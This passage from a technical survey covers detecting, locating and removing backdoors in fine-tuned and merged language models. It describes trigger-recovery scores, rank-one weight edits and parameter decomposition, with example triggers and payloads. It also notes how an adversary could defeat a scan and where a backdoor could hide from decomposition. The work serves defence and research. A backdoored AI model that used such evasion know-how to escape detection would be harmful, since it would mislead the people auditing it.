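Merging adds another reason why a singular direction may not correspond to the backdoor. Take a writing matrix with two inputs and two outputs. A clean contributor changes it by e₁e₁ᵀ, where e₁ = (1, 0) is both the task's input pattern and its output direction. A backdoored contributor changes it by u e₂ᵀ, where e₂ = (0, 1) is the input pattern caused by the trigger and u = (1, 1)/√2 is the payload direction. If both have the same merging coefficient, which affects only the overall size, the merged change is

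ΔW = e₁e₁ᵀ + u e₂ᵀ

The right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of ΔWᵀΔW. The diagonal entries of this matrix are 1 and the off-diagonal entries are 1/√2, so its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, neither of which is the trigger direction e₂.

| | Larger component | Smaller component |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 1.31 | 0.54 |
| Input pattern | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Similarity to the task's input | 0.71 | 0.71 |
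| Similarity to the trigger's input | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Output direction | (0.92, 0.38) | (0.38, −0.92) |
| Similarity to the task's output | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Similarity to the payload | 0.92 | −0.38 |

The larger component responds equally to the task and the trigger, and its output resembles the task's output and the payload equally. A word list made from it would probably mix words from the task with words from the backdoor.

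Singular value decomposition always returns perpendicular output directions, but the task's output and the payload are only 45 degrees apart. If they had been perpendicular and the two changes had differed in size, the decomposition would have recovered both exactly. With perpendicular outputs and changes of equal size, the singular values would be equal, and any rotated pair of directions would be equally valid.

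Removing the larger component from the merged matrix reduces the push towards the payload on a triggered input from 1 to 0.15, but it also reduces the task's output on its own input from 1 to 0.15. Someone who ran only an ASR test could conclude that the component was the backdoor and that the repair had succeeded.

The merging coefficients also affect the mixture. If the backdoor part is only a tenth as large as the task part, the second input pattern lies within about 4 degrees of e₂, so the decomposition nearly isolates the trigger. But the second output direction ends up about 45 degrees from the payload, because it must be perpendicular to the first output direction, which is now almost exactly the task's output.

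Zhong and Raghunathan, Petrowitsch and colleagues, and *ProjLens* all studied individual fine-tunes, so the amount of mixing in real merges is still unknown. An investigator who has the contributing models can avoid mixing between them by decomposing each one's weight change separately, but the backdoored model's own task and backdoor may still share directions.

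## Reading the trigger from the matrices that take in the input

The singular directions of writing matrices can reveal a backdoor's payload but little about its trigger. The reading matrices are a better place to look for the trigger because their inputs lie in the residual stream, where each token produces a characteristic vector. An investigator can measure how much fine-tuning changed each matrix's response to every token in the vocabulary.

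### From the embedding table to the layers

The simplest place to look is a trigger word's row in the embedding table. Zhang and colleagues identified a trigger word there in their work on Fine-mixing. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a related search from a contest to find the triggers planted in several fine-tunes of one base model. One entry measured the distance between each token's rows in every pair of models. For each model, it kept the tokens whose rows differed strongly from those in all the others, which filtered out changes the fine-tunes shared. A gradient-guided search in the same contest found strings that worked better than one model's planted trigger and shared no token with it, so a string that sets off the payload isn't necessarily the attacker's trigger.

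Both searches fail if training leaves the embedding table unchanged, as LoRA usually does. Khilar froze the table in every model, so any trace of the trigger had to be in the layers.

Most methods for recovering a trigger run the suspect model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get the model to leak pieces of its poisoned training data and search them for strings that produce the internal signals typical of a trigger. Khilar's method produces a candidate trigger without running the model, which suits an investigator wary of executing untrusted models.

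### The salience score

Khilar's score, called salience, measures how strongly a fine-tune changed a layer's response to one token:

salience_l(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_l[k]‖

Here k is the token, x_l[k] is the vector it produces at the input of layer l, and the average is over one group of reading matrices in that layer, either attention's query, key and value matrices or the MLP's input matrices. In this method, ΔW is the suspect model's matrix minus the corresponding matrix of a clean fine-tune (the reference), not of the base model.

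The investigator needs the suspect model, its base model and at least six clean fine-tunes of the same base, one of which serves as the reference. The calculation has four steps.

1. The base model processes each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year" and "She explained that". The average of the five inputs that reach layer l at the token's position is x_l[k].
2. The method computes the salience of every token for both groups of matrices in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.
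3. It converts each salience into a standard score, using the clean fine-tunes to determine what is normal for that token.
4. It takes each token's highest standard score, drops tokens that contain digits or punctuation or have fewer than three letters, and returns the token that scores highest.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the first step takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU, and the same vectors can be reused for every fine-tune of that base. Using the embeddings would be quicker, but a token's vector changes as it passes through the layers. Khilar compared embeddings with vectors from the running base model on twelve backdoored models, some of which had no trace of the trigger in the earliest layers. With vectors from the running model, the method returned a word of the trigger in all twelve, counting variants in capitals, compared with eight when it used embeddings. In three of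 the four misses, the trigger's best rank was 186, 268 and 930 with embeddings, and 1 with vectors from the running model.

### Why the raw score misleads

Token saliences from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78 across the vocabulary, so largely the same tokens stood out in both, even though neither model had a trigger. Fine-tuning on almost anything tends to amplify the same directions of the base model, and tokens that lie along those directions score high every time. A ranking of a suspect model's tokens by raw salience therefore mostly reflects its base model.

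To remove this common pattern, Khilar subtracts clean fine-tunes from one another in pairs (five models form ten pairs) and computes every token's salience for each pair. The standard score is then

z_l(k) = (salience_l(k) − mean over clean pairs) / standard deviation over clean pairs

The method also sets a minimum standard deviation, because a token whose clean scores hardly varied could otherwise get a very large value by chance.

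In the capital-city example, the model splits the trigger "Quartz ledger:" into the tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". Suppose two tokens have the following invented scores.

| Token | Salience in the suspect | Mean over clean pairs | Standard deviation | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "whereas" | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "ledger" | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 10 |

"Whereas" has a higher raw score than "ledger", but it scores almost as high in clean models. Standardising the scores puts "ledger" ahead, because this fine-tune changed the response to it far more than clean fine-tunes do. In the actual experiment, "ledger" ranked first among all 49,152 tokens. An investigator would still have to guess the rest of the phrase and run the model to see whether the phrase triggers the payload.

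In Khilar's tests on three trigger phrases, the method returned a trigger token for all three with standardisation and for none without it. The clean fine-tunes do not have to match the suspect model's task, since models trained on an unrelated task gave the right result for all six phrases tested.

A similar correction across layers made the results worse. Clean fine-tunes produce much higher standard scores in some layers than in others, so Khilar tried dividing each score by the highest score a clean model produced in the same place. On ordinary backdoors, correct results fell from eight of eight to three of eight. Noise and signal were both strongest where fine-tuning had changed the weights most, so the division reduced both.

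### The test on new trigger phrases

Khilar developed the method on 23 trigger designs, wrote down the complete procedure, and then applied it unchanged to new backdoors. A result counted as correct only if the single token the method returned was part of the trigger phrase.

| Model | Trigger phrases | Training runs per phrase | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 4 | 2 | 8 of 8 |
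| GPT-2-medium | 2 | 3 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 3 | 6 of 6 |

The 14 out of 14 result leaves out Qwen, because even its clean fine-tunes answered only 57 per cent of the questions correctly. The two remaining models differ in how they normalise activations, represent word positions and store their weights, so the result doesn't depend on one architecture.

But the 14 backdoors used only six phrases. The two GPT-2 phrases had appeared in experiments that influenced the choice of layers, so only the eight SmolLM2 models tested the finished procedure on new phrases. Every model learned the same synthetic task with the same payload, and none had more than half a billion parameters.

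The decoys in the training data also don't rule out word frequency as an explanation for the result. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:", each as common as the trigger. Across the trigger and its five decoys, "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in three phrases, and every other word occurs in only one. Each word of the trigger therefore appeared three times as often as any word found only in a decoy, so a method that returned the most frequent unusual word would also have found part of the trigger.

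Two of Khilar's development experiments suggest that frequency is not the whole explanation. In one, the reference model had also been trained on the unusual phrases, which should cancel much of the effect of frequency. The method still returned a trigger token for four of six phrases, but a decoy's token for the other two.

The other experiment used the trigger "Zenith protocol:" and an honest twin, a model trained on the same prompts but with only correct answers. Khilar used raw salience relative to the base model. "Protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models, 107th in the honest twin and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. Most of the word's rise in rank came from training on the phrase, and the rest came from the backdoor.

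The highest standard score can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor. When Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among clean models, it flagged every backdoored model. However, two of six clean models narrowly exceeded the threshold because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight change to a typical size removed both false alarms without missing any backdoors in that test.

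An adversary who knows the score can defeat it at no cost to either the backdoor or ordinary accuracy.

### The backdoor without the trace, and the trace without the backdoor

Khilar's reset of every scanned weight removed the trace but left the attack success rate (ASR) at 0.97. The scan covers only the reading matrices of every other layer up to layer 8, so the reset left the layers in between, and all the writing matrices, at their trained values. Resetting the early layers cumulatively did remove the backdoor, although no single window of four layers was necessary for it. Khilar summarises this by saying that the backdoor depends on roughly the first eight layers together, which fits two of the three models, but the third needed 15 layers reset.

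A high score can also reflect past poisoning in a model that is now harmless. One Qwen model had lost its backdoor during further training on clean data, yet the method still ranked a token of the old trigger first. This would be expected if the clean training had cancelled the trigger's effect in a later layer but left the earlier change in place.

Studies of activations suggest why so many early layers can take part. In one of the Gaperon models, Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at every trigger position and recovered almost the whole effect from layer 0 onwards. The trigger's words are therefore available to each early layer, and the error signal during poisoned training can adapt each of those layers to the words.

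The same studies give some reason to keep scanning early layers in larger models. Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger's representation still formed in the first four to seven layers of their 24-billion-parameter model, which has more layers than their smaller ones. They suggest that recognition may always happen near the input rather than at a fixed fraction of the depth. Khilar's scan stopped at layer 8 in networks of both 24 and 32 layers, but it was not tested on deeper networks.

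### Why an edit built from the same token works

The token that the method returns can nevertheless help to switch the backdoor off. Khilar used it to build a rank-one edit that removes the token's direction from what the matrices of layers 0 to 5 respond to. In general, an edit of this kind replaces a matrix W with

W′ = W − (W x) xᵀ / ‖x‖²

where x is the token's vector. Since W′x = 0, the edited matrix no longer responds to the token, while its response to any perpendicular vector stays the same.

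The table gives results for 17 backdoored models from the development stage. A model passed if its ASR fell below 0.10, its accuracy stayed within five points and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, stayed within 5 per cent.

| Treatment | Mean ASR | Mean clean accuracy | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | – |
| Edit for the top-ranked token | 0.14 | 0.82 | 14 |
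| Edit for the top two tokens | 0.18 | 0.73 | 10 |
| Edit for the top three tokens | 0.30 | 0.61 | 6 |
| Edit for a random token | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0 |
| One pass of clean fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0 |

The averages for each trigger phrase show that the edit failed when the method had returned a wrong word. The method had returned a word of the trigger in 15 models, and the edit reduced ASR to zero in 14 of them and to about a third in the other. In the remaining two models, where the word was wrong, ASR stayed at 1.00. One of the wrong words was "capital", which the model needs for every question about capital cities, and removing it reduced clean accuracy to almost zero. A model that can no longer answer may repeat the user's guess, which counts as a successful attack. That probably also explains why removing more tokens raised the mean ASR.

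Resetting the weights hardly affects the backdoor, while a small edit to matrices of the same kind removes it, because the two operations remove different things. Suppose a matrix's response to "ledger" has a length of 10 in the base model, and poisoned training changes it by 0.05. That could be an unusually large change for one token and so give the token a high standard score. Resetting the matrix removes the 0.05 but leaves the 10, so the matrix still passes on the information that "ledger" is present, and other fine-tuned weights can turn this into the payload. The edit removes the whole response, including the part that the base model had before poisoning.

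The side effects support this explanation. Editing out one random token raised perplexity by 23 per cent, although editing out another raised it by only 3.6 per cent. Fine-tuning had changed the weights by about a thousandth of their size, so an edit that touched only this change could hardly have raised perplexity by 23 per cent. The first edit must have also removed part of the base model's own response.

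If the edit works by making early layers insensitive to a word, deleting that word from the prompt should have much the same effect. Khilar tested this on six trigger phrases, and deletion worked slightly better, with a mean ASR of 0.05 against 0.10 for the edit. Clean accuracy was 0.88 with deletion and 0.86 with the edit. For "Violet ledger:", the ASR was 0.59 after the edit and 0.23 after deleting "ledger", so the rest of the phrase was sometimes enough to set off the payload.

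The edit therefore confirms that the backdoor depends on the model detecting the trigger word. It doesn't show that the backdoor is stored in the edited matrices, since deleting the trigger word from the prompt would also stop the backdoor. The edit's practical advantage over a filter is that the protection stays in the weights when someone redistributes the model.

### Scoring the vocabulary against singular directions

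Petrowitsch and colleagues search the reading matrices in a different way, with a score they call ΔW_r. They subtract the base model's matrix from the suspect's and decompose the difference. For a token that produces the residual vector h, the size of the change in the matrix's response is given by

‖ΔW_r h‖² = Σ σ_i² (v_iᵀ h)²

where the v_i are the input directions to which the change responds and the σ_i are their gains. Salience is based on this whole sum. ΔW_r uses only the four directions with the largest gains in each matrix and looks for tokens whose vectors point along at least one of them.

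To obtain the vectors, the researchers run the suspect model on a short fixed instruction followed by each token in turn. They compute the cosine similarity between each resulting vector and each direction, then standardise it over the vocabulary. For each layer, they keep each token's best match, standardise again, and average over the first eight layers.

| | Salience | ΔW_r |
|---|---|---|
| Model subtracted from the suspect | A clean fine-tune | The base model |
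| Model that supplies the token vectors | The base model | The suspect |
| Part of the weight difference used | All of it | Four input directions per matrix |
| Standard of comparison | The same token in clean fine-tunes | Other tokens in the same suspect |
| Combination of layers | Highest score | Average |

Petrowitsch and colleagues applied ΔW_r to their six backdoored models and to the matched controls. The table gives the best rank of any trigger token among 72,558 candidates. The last column gives the trigger's rank in the backdoored model under a variant of the score that uses random directions instead of the real ones.

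| Trigger | Backdoored model | Matched control | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment marker | 811 | 106 | 3,388 |
| Rare string | 112 | 150 | 3,868 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 1 | 5,605 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 10,225 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 | 4,420 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | 19,410 |

In the last four rows, the score ranked a trigger word first or second, and the random directions show that this was not chance. These rows are still not clear detections, because the score ranked the trigger almost as high in control models that had no backdoor. Fine-tuning had taught both kinds of model to detect the phrase, and ΔW_r cannot show whether the phrase also activates any behavior.

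For the deployment marker and the rare string, the highest-ranked words were "hate" and "whale", which come from the payload. During training, a model also takes in the words of the answers it learns to continue. In these two models, the same words recurred in every triggered answer, so they dominated the change in the reading matrices. In the control for the deployment marker, which was trained without such answers, the trigger ranked even higher than in the backdoored model. Triggers therefore tend to appear in the reading matrices and payloads in the writing matrices, but not always.

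The word "assistant" was among the top ten candidates for all six backdoored models, probably because all the training examples shared a chat format. If so, comparing the models with clean fine-tunes might have removed it, but Petrowitsch and colleagues compared each token only with the rest of the vocabulary.

Other methods that need neither a known payload nor optimisation mostly ranked the trigger lower. The singular directions of the writing matrices, which Zhong and Raghunathan use for monitoring, placed it between 625th and 30,565th. The leakage step from Bullwinkel and colleagues ranked it 2,950th at best, although their full method then tests the strings it extracts.

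A behavioural test was more specific when it worked. Petrowitsch and colleagues added each token to three ordinary prompts and measured how much it changed the suspect model's next-token predictions relative to the base model's. For the full fine-tune with "BadMagic", a trigger token ranked second in the backdoored model and 19,424th in the control. In the other five models, no trigger token ranked higher than 1,196th, perhaps because a single token was not enough to activate the backdoor or because the backdoor's effect appeared only later in the answer.

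An investigator could use the weights to make a shortlist of candidate triggers, then test each one in varied prompts, including prompts with longer phrases built from it. Testing a few dozen candidates thoroughly takes much less compute than testing the whole vocabulary. The shortlist should include candidates that rank below the payload's words.

Salience seems to have the same problem in part, since training Khilar's honest twin on the phrase alone brought "protocol" to 107th place. The gap between the twin and the backdoored models is larger than the gaps in the last table for "BadMagic" and the two topics, but it was measured on only one phrase and with raw salience. A stronger test would apply the finished method to matched controls for all the new phrases.

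### Merged models

Neither study scored a merged model, and merging should make the trace fainter. Suppose that a token produces a response of length 3 in one backdoored contributor's weight change and of length 1 in each of nine clean ones, with all ten responses perpendicular to one another. Plain averaging gives a combined length of

√(3² + 9 × 1²) / 10 ≈ 0.42

compared with √10 / 10 ≈ 0.32 if all ten contributors were clean. The token's response was three times the normal size in the backdoored contributor, but in the merge it is only about a third larger than normal. Whether it still stands out depends on how much the responses of clean merges vary, so the comparison would need clean merges of a similar kind rather than single fine-tunes.

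An investigator who has the contributing models can avoid this loss by scoring each one separately. If a trigger word ranks high in only one model, that would suggest the backdoor came from that model. If it ranks high in several, they may share a backdoored ancestor, or they may have been trained on the same unusual phrase for harmless reasons. The investigator can distinguish these cases only by running the models on the phrase.

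## Splitting a network's weights into learned components

Salience and singular directions measure how strongly fine-tuning changed a matrix's response, so both can pick out a trigger phrase even if the model does nothing unusual when the phrase appears. Parameter decomposition instead trains a set of simple pieces that add up to the network's weights, so that the network's output on any one input depends on only a few of them. If a backdoor had its own pieces, the output would depend on them only when the input contained the trigger.

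### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first of these methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. Each component is a complete set of weights for the network, and the components sum to the original weights. For every input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output, keeps the k most influential, and trains their sum to reproduce the full network's output. A penalty on the rank of the active components favors simpler components that span fewer layers.

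Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, describe three problems with this method. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network. The user has to choose k in advance, although nobody knows how many components a real input needs, and the results were very sensitive to k. Finally, gradients measure the effect of a tiny change to a component, which is often a poor guide to the effect of removing the whole component.

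Their stochastic method avoids the first problem by splitting each matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

V_c is the input pattern that piece c responds to, and U_c is the direction it outputs. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, each piece consists of 2,000 numbers instead of a million. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and the pieces need not be perpendicular to one another.

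### Random masks in place of gradients

Instead of using k and the gradients, the stochastic method gives each subcomponent a causal importance g_c(x), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input x. Removing all or part of a subcomponent with importance 0 doesn't change the network's output, while a subcomponent with importance 1 must stay in full. A very small network for each subcomponent predicts g_c(x) from V_c · a, which measures how well the vector a entering the matrix matches the subcomponent's pattern.

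The pieces and the importance networks train together, repeating five steps.

1. The original network processes an input, and the method records its output and the vectors that enter each matrix.
2. The small networks predict the importance of every subcomponent.
3. The method draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and computes a mask, m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c.
4. It builds new matrices W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ and runs the network again with these in place of the originals.
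5. It adjusts the pieces and the importance networks to reduce the total loss.

With an importance of 0.2 and a random draw of 0.5, the mask is 0.6. With an importance of 1, the mask is 1 whatever the draw. The total loss combines three requirements:

L_faithfulness = (1/N) Σ (W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ)²

L_reconstruction = average over draws of D( f(x | W′), f(x | W) )

L_minimality = Σ_c |g_c(x)|^p

The faithfulness loss trains the pieces to add up to the original matrices, and its outer sum covers all N weights. The reconstruction loss compares the outputs of the masked and original networks. For language models, the distance D is usually the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. A second version of this loss masks one matrix at a time, which makes training less noisy. The minimality loss, in which p is a positive constant, pushes every importance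 towards zero. If the importance of a piece that the network needs falls too low, some random masks will weaken that piece, which will change the output and raise the reconstruction loss.

The masks are random because using the importances themselves as masks, though simpler, would allow a decomposition unrelated to the network. Training could produce a separate component for every training example and switch on only the right one, like a lookup table. Random masks prevent this because they leave the supposedly unneeded components partly switched on, and thousands of such components would interfere with one another.

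### More directions than dimensions

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network compresses five input features into two dimensions, so its first matrix has two rows and five columns, one for each feature. Singular value decomposition can split this matrix into at most two pieces, and their output directions must be perpendicular. Of the stochastic method's 20 subcomponents, five matched the five columns almost exactly in direction and to within about 1 per cent in length, and the other 15 shrank to almost zero. The earlier, attribution-based method had found components about 10 per cent too short.

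The same freedom could help with the merged matrix in which singular value decomposition mixed a task with a backdoor. Both singular components respond to both the task and the trigger, so the network would need both components on every input. If the matrix were split into the two contributors' original changes, the network would need only one of them on each input. The minimality loss would therefore favour the original split, provided that the training data include both task inputs and inputs with the trigger.

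The method can't separate pieces that the network always uses together. In another toy network, which computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, the MLP's input matrix split into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. The output matrix split into 50 subcomponents that were all active at once and had no individual meaning. The attribution-based method had split that matrix into about 100 components, a result that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute to a badly chosen k. If a backdoor used a block of weights that ordinary inputs also use as a whole, the decomposition would probably return the block without splitting it further.

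### Adversarial masks

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that random masks were too weak a test for language models. A decomposition could do well on average over random masks even though some masks made its predictions worse than chance. Their method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition, therefore also searches for harmful masks. An optimiser adjusts the r values to increase the reconstruction loss, while the pieces and importances are trained to reduce it.

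A second change deals with rank-one pieces that serve two unrelated purposes. The minimality loss gives no reason to split such a piece, since either way the network needs one piece at a time. The new method adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses. For a subcomponent that the network needs in full at n text positions in a batch, it is proportional to

n · log₂(1 + n)

If one subcomponent serves two purposes at 500 positions each, its penalty is 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. Splitting it into two subcomponents, one for each purpose, reduces the total penalty by 10 per cent, to about 8,970. If one purpose is instead an ordinary task at 990 positions and the other is a backdoor at 10, splitting reduces the penalty by less than 1 per cent, to about 9,890. The penalty therefore does little to separate a rare backdoor into its own subcomponent during training.

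The method also keeps track of whatever the pieces fail to cover. This remainder is

Δ = W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ

and its importance is zero by definition, so the masks may remove it at any time. A separate penalty keeps it small. Finally, one large transformer replaces the many small importance networks and predicts all the importances from the activations of every layer.

### Decomposing a small language model

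Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on a large collection of English text and code. They decomposed all 24 matrices of the attention blocks and MLPs into 38,912 subcomponents, of which just under 10,000 were still in use at the end of the decomposition. On average, each text position needed 205 of them. The decomposition left out the embedding table, so a backdoor that depended partly on a trigger word's row in that table would be only partly visible.

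The next table shows how well different selections of subcomponents, without the remainder, predict ordinary text. The last column gives the fraction of its training run that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Parts kept | Loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents in full | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
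| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents marked as important thus predict text about as well as the model did after an eighth of its training. The one published figure for a sparse autoencoder is slightly lower, at 10 per cent. It came from replacing a single layer of GPT-4, and the models are too different to compare closely.

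The decomposition was much less robust to harmful masks. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Some of this is expected, because a search can combine many tiny, irrelevant contributions until they change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues consider complete robustness too strict a demand, but they don't know how much is enough.

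The number of subcomponents in use, counted by a slightly different criterion, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available ranged from half to four times the standard, so making more available did not produce ever finer pieces. By contrast, transcoders, which replace each MLP with a wide, sparsely active substitute, used more features whenever more were available.

Repeating the decomposition from a different random start produced only partly similar subcomponents. The average cosine similarity between a subcomponent in one run and its closest match in another was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. Anyone who traced a backdoor to particular subcomponents would therefore have to check that other runs led to the same weights.

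The method also takes a lot of compute. The decomposition processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model's original training, and each step required several passes through the network. Based on its published dimensions, the transformer that predicts importance has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses.

### Tracing two predictions

To explain a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and train new importance values for one prompt, requiring only that the prediction stay the same. In both of their case studies, an earlier word or symbol determines a later one, as a backdoor trigger does.

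In the first case, the model is given "The princess lost" and assigns "her" a probability of 0.59. A search with adversarial masks kept 150 subcomponents. The strongest pathway carries gender information from "princess" to the next position through attention in the last layer. Another pathway responds to the verb and makes an object pronoun more likely. Removing one attention subcomponent from the complete model changed its top prediction to "his". When the prompt began with "The prince" instead, the search kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which it had also kept at the same positions for "The princess".

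A simpler search, which used the importance values directly as masks, kept only six subcomponents. These gave "her" a probability of 0.90, higher than in the complete model, and they also worked when "lady" replaced "princess". But when an adversary chose the masks for the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six could produce the word, but they did not suppress the pathways that favour other words. A search for the cause of a payload could fail in the same way, by returning a small set of weights that produces the payload but leaves out much of what the backdoored model does.

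Even the larger set was incomplete, since adversarial masks reduced the probability of "her" from 0.59 to 0.44.

In the second case study, the model sees an opening angle bracket followed by "u,v" and gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.55. The search kept 158 subcomponents, including two in the writing matrices of the last two MLPs. Removing one of these two lowered the probability to 0.16, removing the other lowered it to 0.24, and removing both lowered it to 0.05. The probability moved to other closing symbols, so these two subcomponents seem to determine which closing symbol the model predicts, rather than whether it predicts one. Removing the attention outputs of the second or third layer at that position lowered the closing angle bracket's probability to about 0.02.

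### Editing one subcomponent by hand

In a separate experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues changed a behaviour by editing a single subcomponent. Six subcomponents in one MLP writing matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and respond weakly or not at all to the same character elsewhere. The researchers kept the input pattern V of one of the six and replaced its output direction U, so that the model would complete any emoticon with the letter "o", making a surprised face.

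The edit worked, but a LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, both near the emoticons and in other text. An adapter trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. LoRA had a slight advantage in this comparison because the researchers used the subcomponent to find the training examples. They say they chose emoticons because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to them.

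A defender repairing a backdoor would delete a subcomponent rather than redirect it. The emoticon result makes this plausible for a behaviour with a clear, narrow condition. But it also shows that one behaviour can involve several similar subcomponents, so deleting one might leave the others working.

### How a decomposition would attribute a backdoor

In Khilar's capital-city model, a subcomponent that carried the backdoor would have an importance near 1 on prompts with the trigger and near 0 on prompts with a decoy phrase or no added phrase. A subcomponent that only processed unusual openings would be about as important on decoy prompts as on trigger prompts. Comparing phrases within one model also avoids matching subcomponents across two separate decompositions, which would be difficult because the similarity between runs is low.

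Importance has an advantage over the scores that failed on matched controls. A matrix may respond strongly to the trigger in a harmless control, but if the response never affects an output, the minimality loss should push its importance to zero. However, a language model also predicts the words of the trigger phrase, so a subcomponent that helps to predict "ledger" after "Quartz" would be important at that position even in the control. Training new importances for the answer alone, as in the two case studies, would exclude this subcomponent.

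Subcomponents might also describe how a model recognizes a trigger more compactly than attention heads do. In the decomposed model, most of the subcomponents that form attention's queries and keys span several heads. One pair directs attention to recent words, and removing its contribution eliminated that pattern in every head where it had been at least moderately strong. In the Gaperon model that Kulumba and colleagues studied, many heads each contributed a little to recognizing the trigger. If those heads work together in the same way, a few subcomponents could represent an effect that looks diffuse, but no one has decomposed a Gaperon model.

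A subcomponent's high importance would not prove that the backdoor depends on it. Suppose that subcomponents A and B can each produce the payload, and that having both adds nothing. If A has an importance of 1 and B has 0, the payload survives every possible mask because A is always present. This assignment also has a lower minimality loss than marking both as important. But removing A from the real model leaves B, so the backdoor still works. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey acknowledge that networks can compensate for a missing part in this way. Khilar's backdoors may have had such backups, so an investigator would still need to remove the subcomponents and measure ASR.

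Grouping the subcomponents is another difficulty. A backdoor normally uses weights in several matrices, and the 2026 method combines subcomponents into larger components when they tend to be important at the same text position. But a trigger can appear many words before the payload, so the subcomponents that detect the trigger and those that produce the payload might never be important at the same position. The method would then treat them as unrelated.

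### When the trigger is missing from the data

All of this assumes that the data used for the decomposition contain the trigger. Both the stochastic and the adversarial method count weights as unimportant if removing them changes no output on those data, even if the weights would produce a harmful answer on an input that the dataset lacks.

The decomposition would still have to include the backdoor's weights, because the components and the remainder must add up to the original matrix. Suppose that poisoned training added the term e tᵀ, which pushes the output towards the payload, and that no ordinary input overlaps with the trigger's pattern t. The decomposition could put e tᵀ in any of three places without changing any output on its data.

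- **The remainder.** The penalty on its size discourages this, but a small change may fit within the error that training tolerates.
- **An unused subcomponent.** About 29,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents were unused in the language model. In the toy networks, unused subcomponents had almost no weight, so a large one with no apparent function might be a useful warning sign.
- **An ordinary subcomponent.** If an existing piece e vᵀ already promotes the payload's words in some legitimate context, the sum e(v + t)ᵀ still has rank one and behaves identically on all the data. Someone who labelled the piece from ordinary examples would describe v and never notice t.

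The remainder could be large enough to hide a fine-tune. According to the published losses, the mean squared size of its entries at the end of training was 0.0000024. This corresponds to about 0.0015 per weight, close to the 0.002 that Yu and colleagues gave as the usual upper limit for changes from fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different models, but it suggests that a decomposition of a fine-tuned model's full weights could leave out an untriggered backdoor and still meet the usual standard of accuracy.

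The results can also omit rare triggers that appear in the data. Bushnaq and colleagues counted a subcomponent as in use if its average importance exceeded one in a million. A subcomponent needed only for a trigger at one position in two million would fall below that limit, even though 13 billion tokens would contain about 6,500 examples. The omission would also be hard to detect from the average loss, which would rise by only 0.000005 if losing the backdoor raised the loss by 10 at each of those positions.

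An investigator who later discovers the trigger can train new importances for a triggered prompt, which took 2,000 to 4,000 steps in the case studies. But this search doesn't change the subcomponents, so it cannot recover a backdoor from the remainder. If the trigger's pattern has become part of an ordinary subcomponent, the search will return the whole subcomponent. Decomposing the model again with triggered prompts in the data would be safer. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing a model for a narrow set of data might take considerably less compute than decomposing it for all text.

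Parameter decomposition is therefore better suited to explaining a known trigger than to finding an unknown one. A method like Khilar's could supply a shortlist of candidate phrases to include in the data.

### The missing test

No one seems to have tried these methods on a backdoor. A search of arXiv for papers since June 2025 found no parameter decomposition of a backdoored or fine-tuned model. The three papers that introduced the methods study toy networks and one ordinary language model. The closest work, by Antoun and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues, uses sparse autoencoders, which split activations rather than weights.

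Bushnaq and colleagues mention one promising extension, which is to decompose only the weight change from fine-tuning. The masked matrix would then be

W′ = W_base + Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ

where the pieces and the remainder add up to ΔW instead of W. With every mask at zero, this is the base model. A subcomponent would be important only if the fine-tuned model needed that part of the change to produce its output. The remainder would also be easier to judge, because one could compare its size with that of the fine-tune instead of the much larger original weights.

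A first test could use a small model with a known backdoor, decoy phrases and a matched control.

1. Decompose the weight change twice, once with triggered prompts in the data and once without, to see how much the result depends on them.
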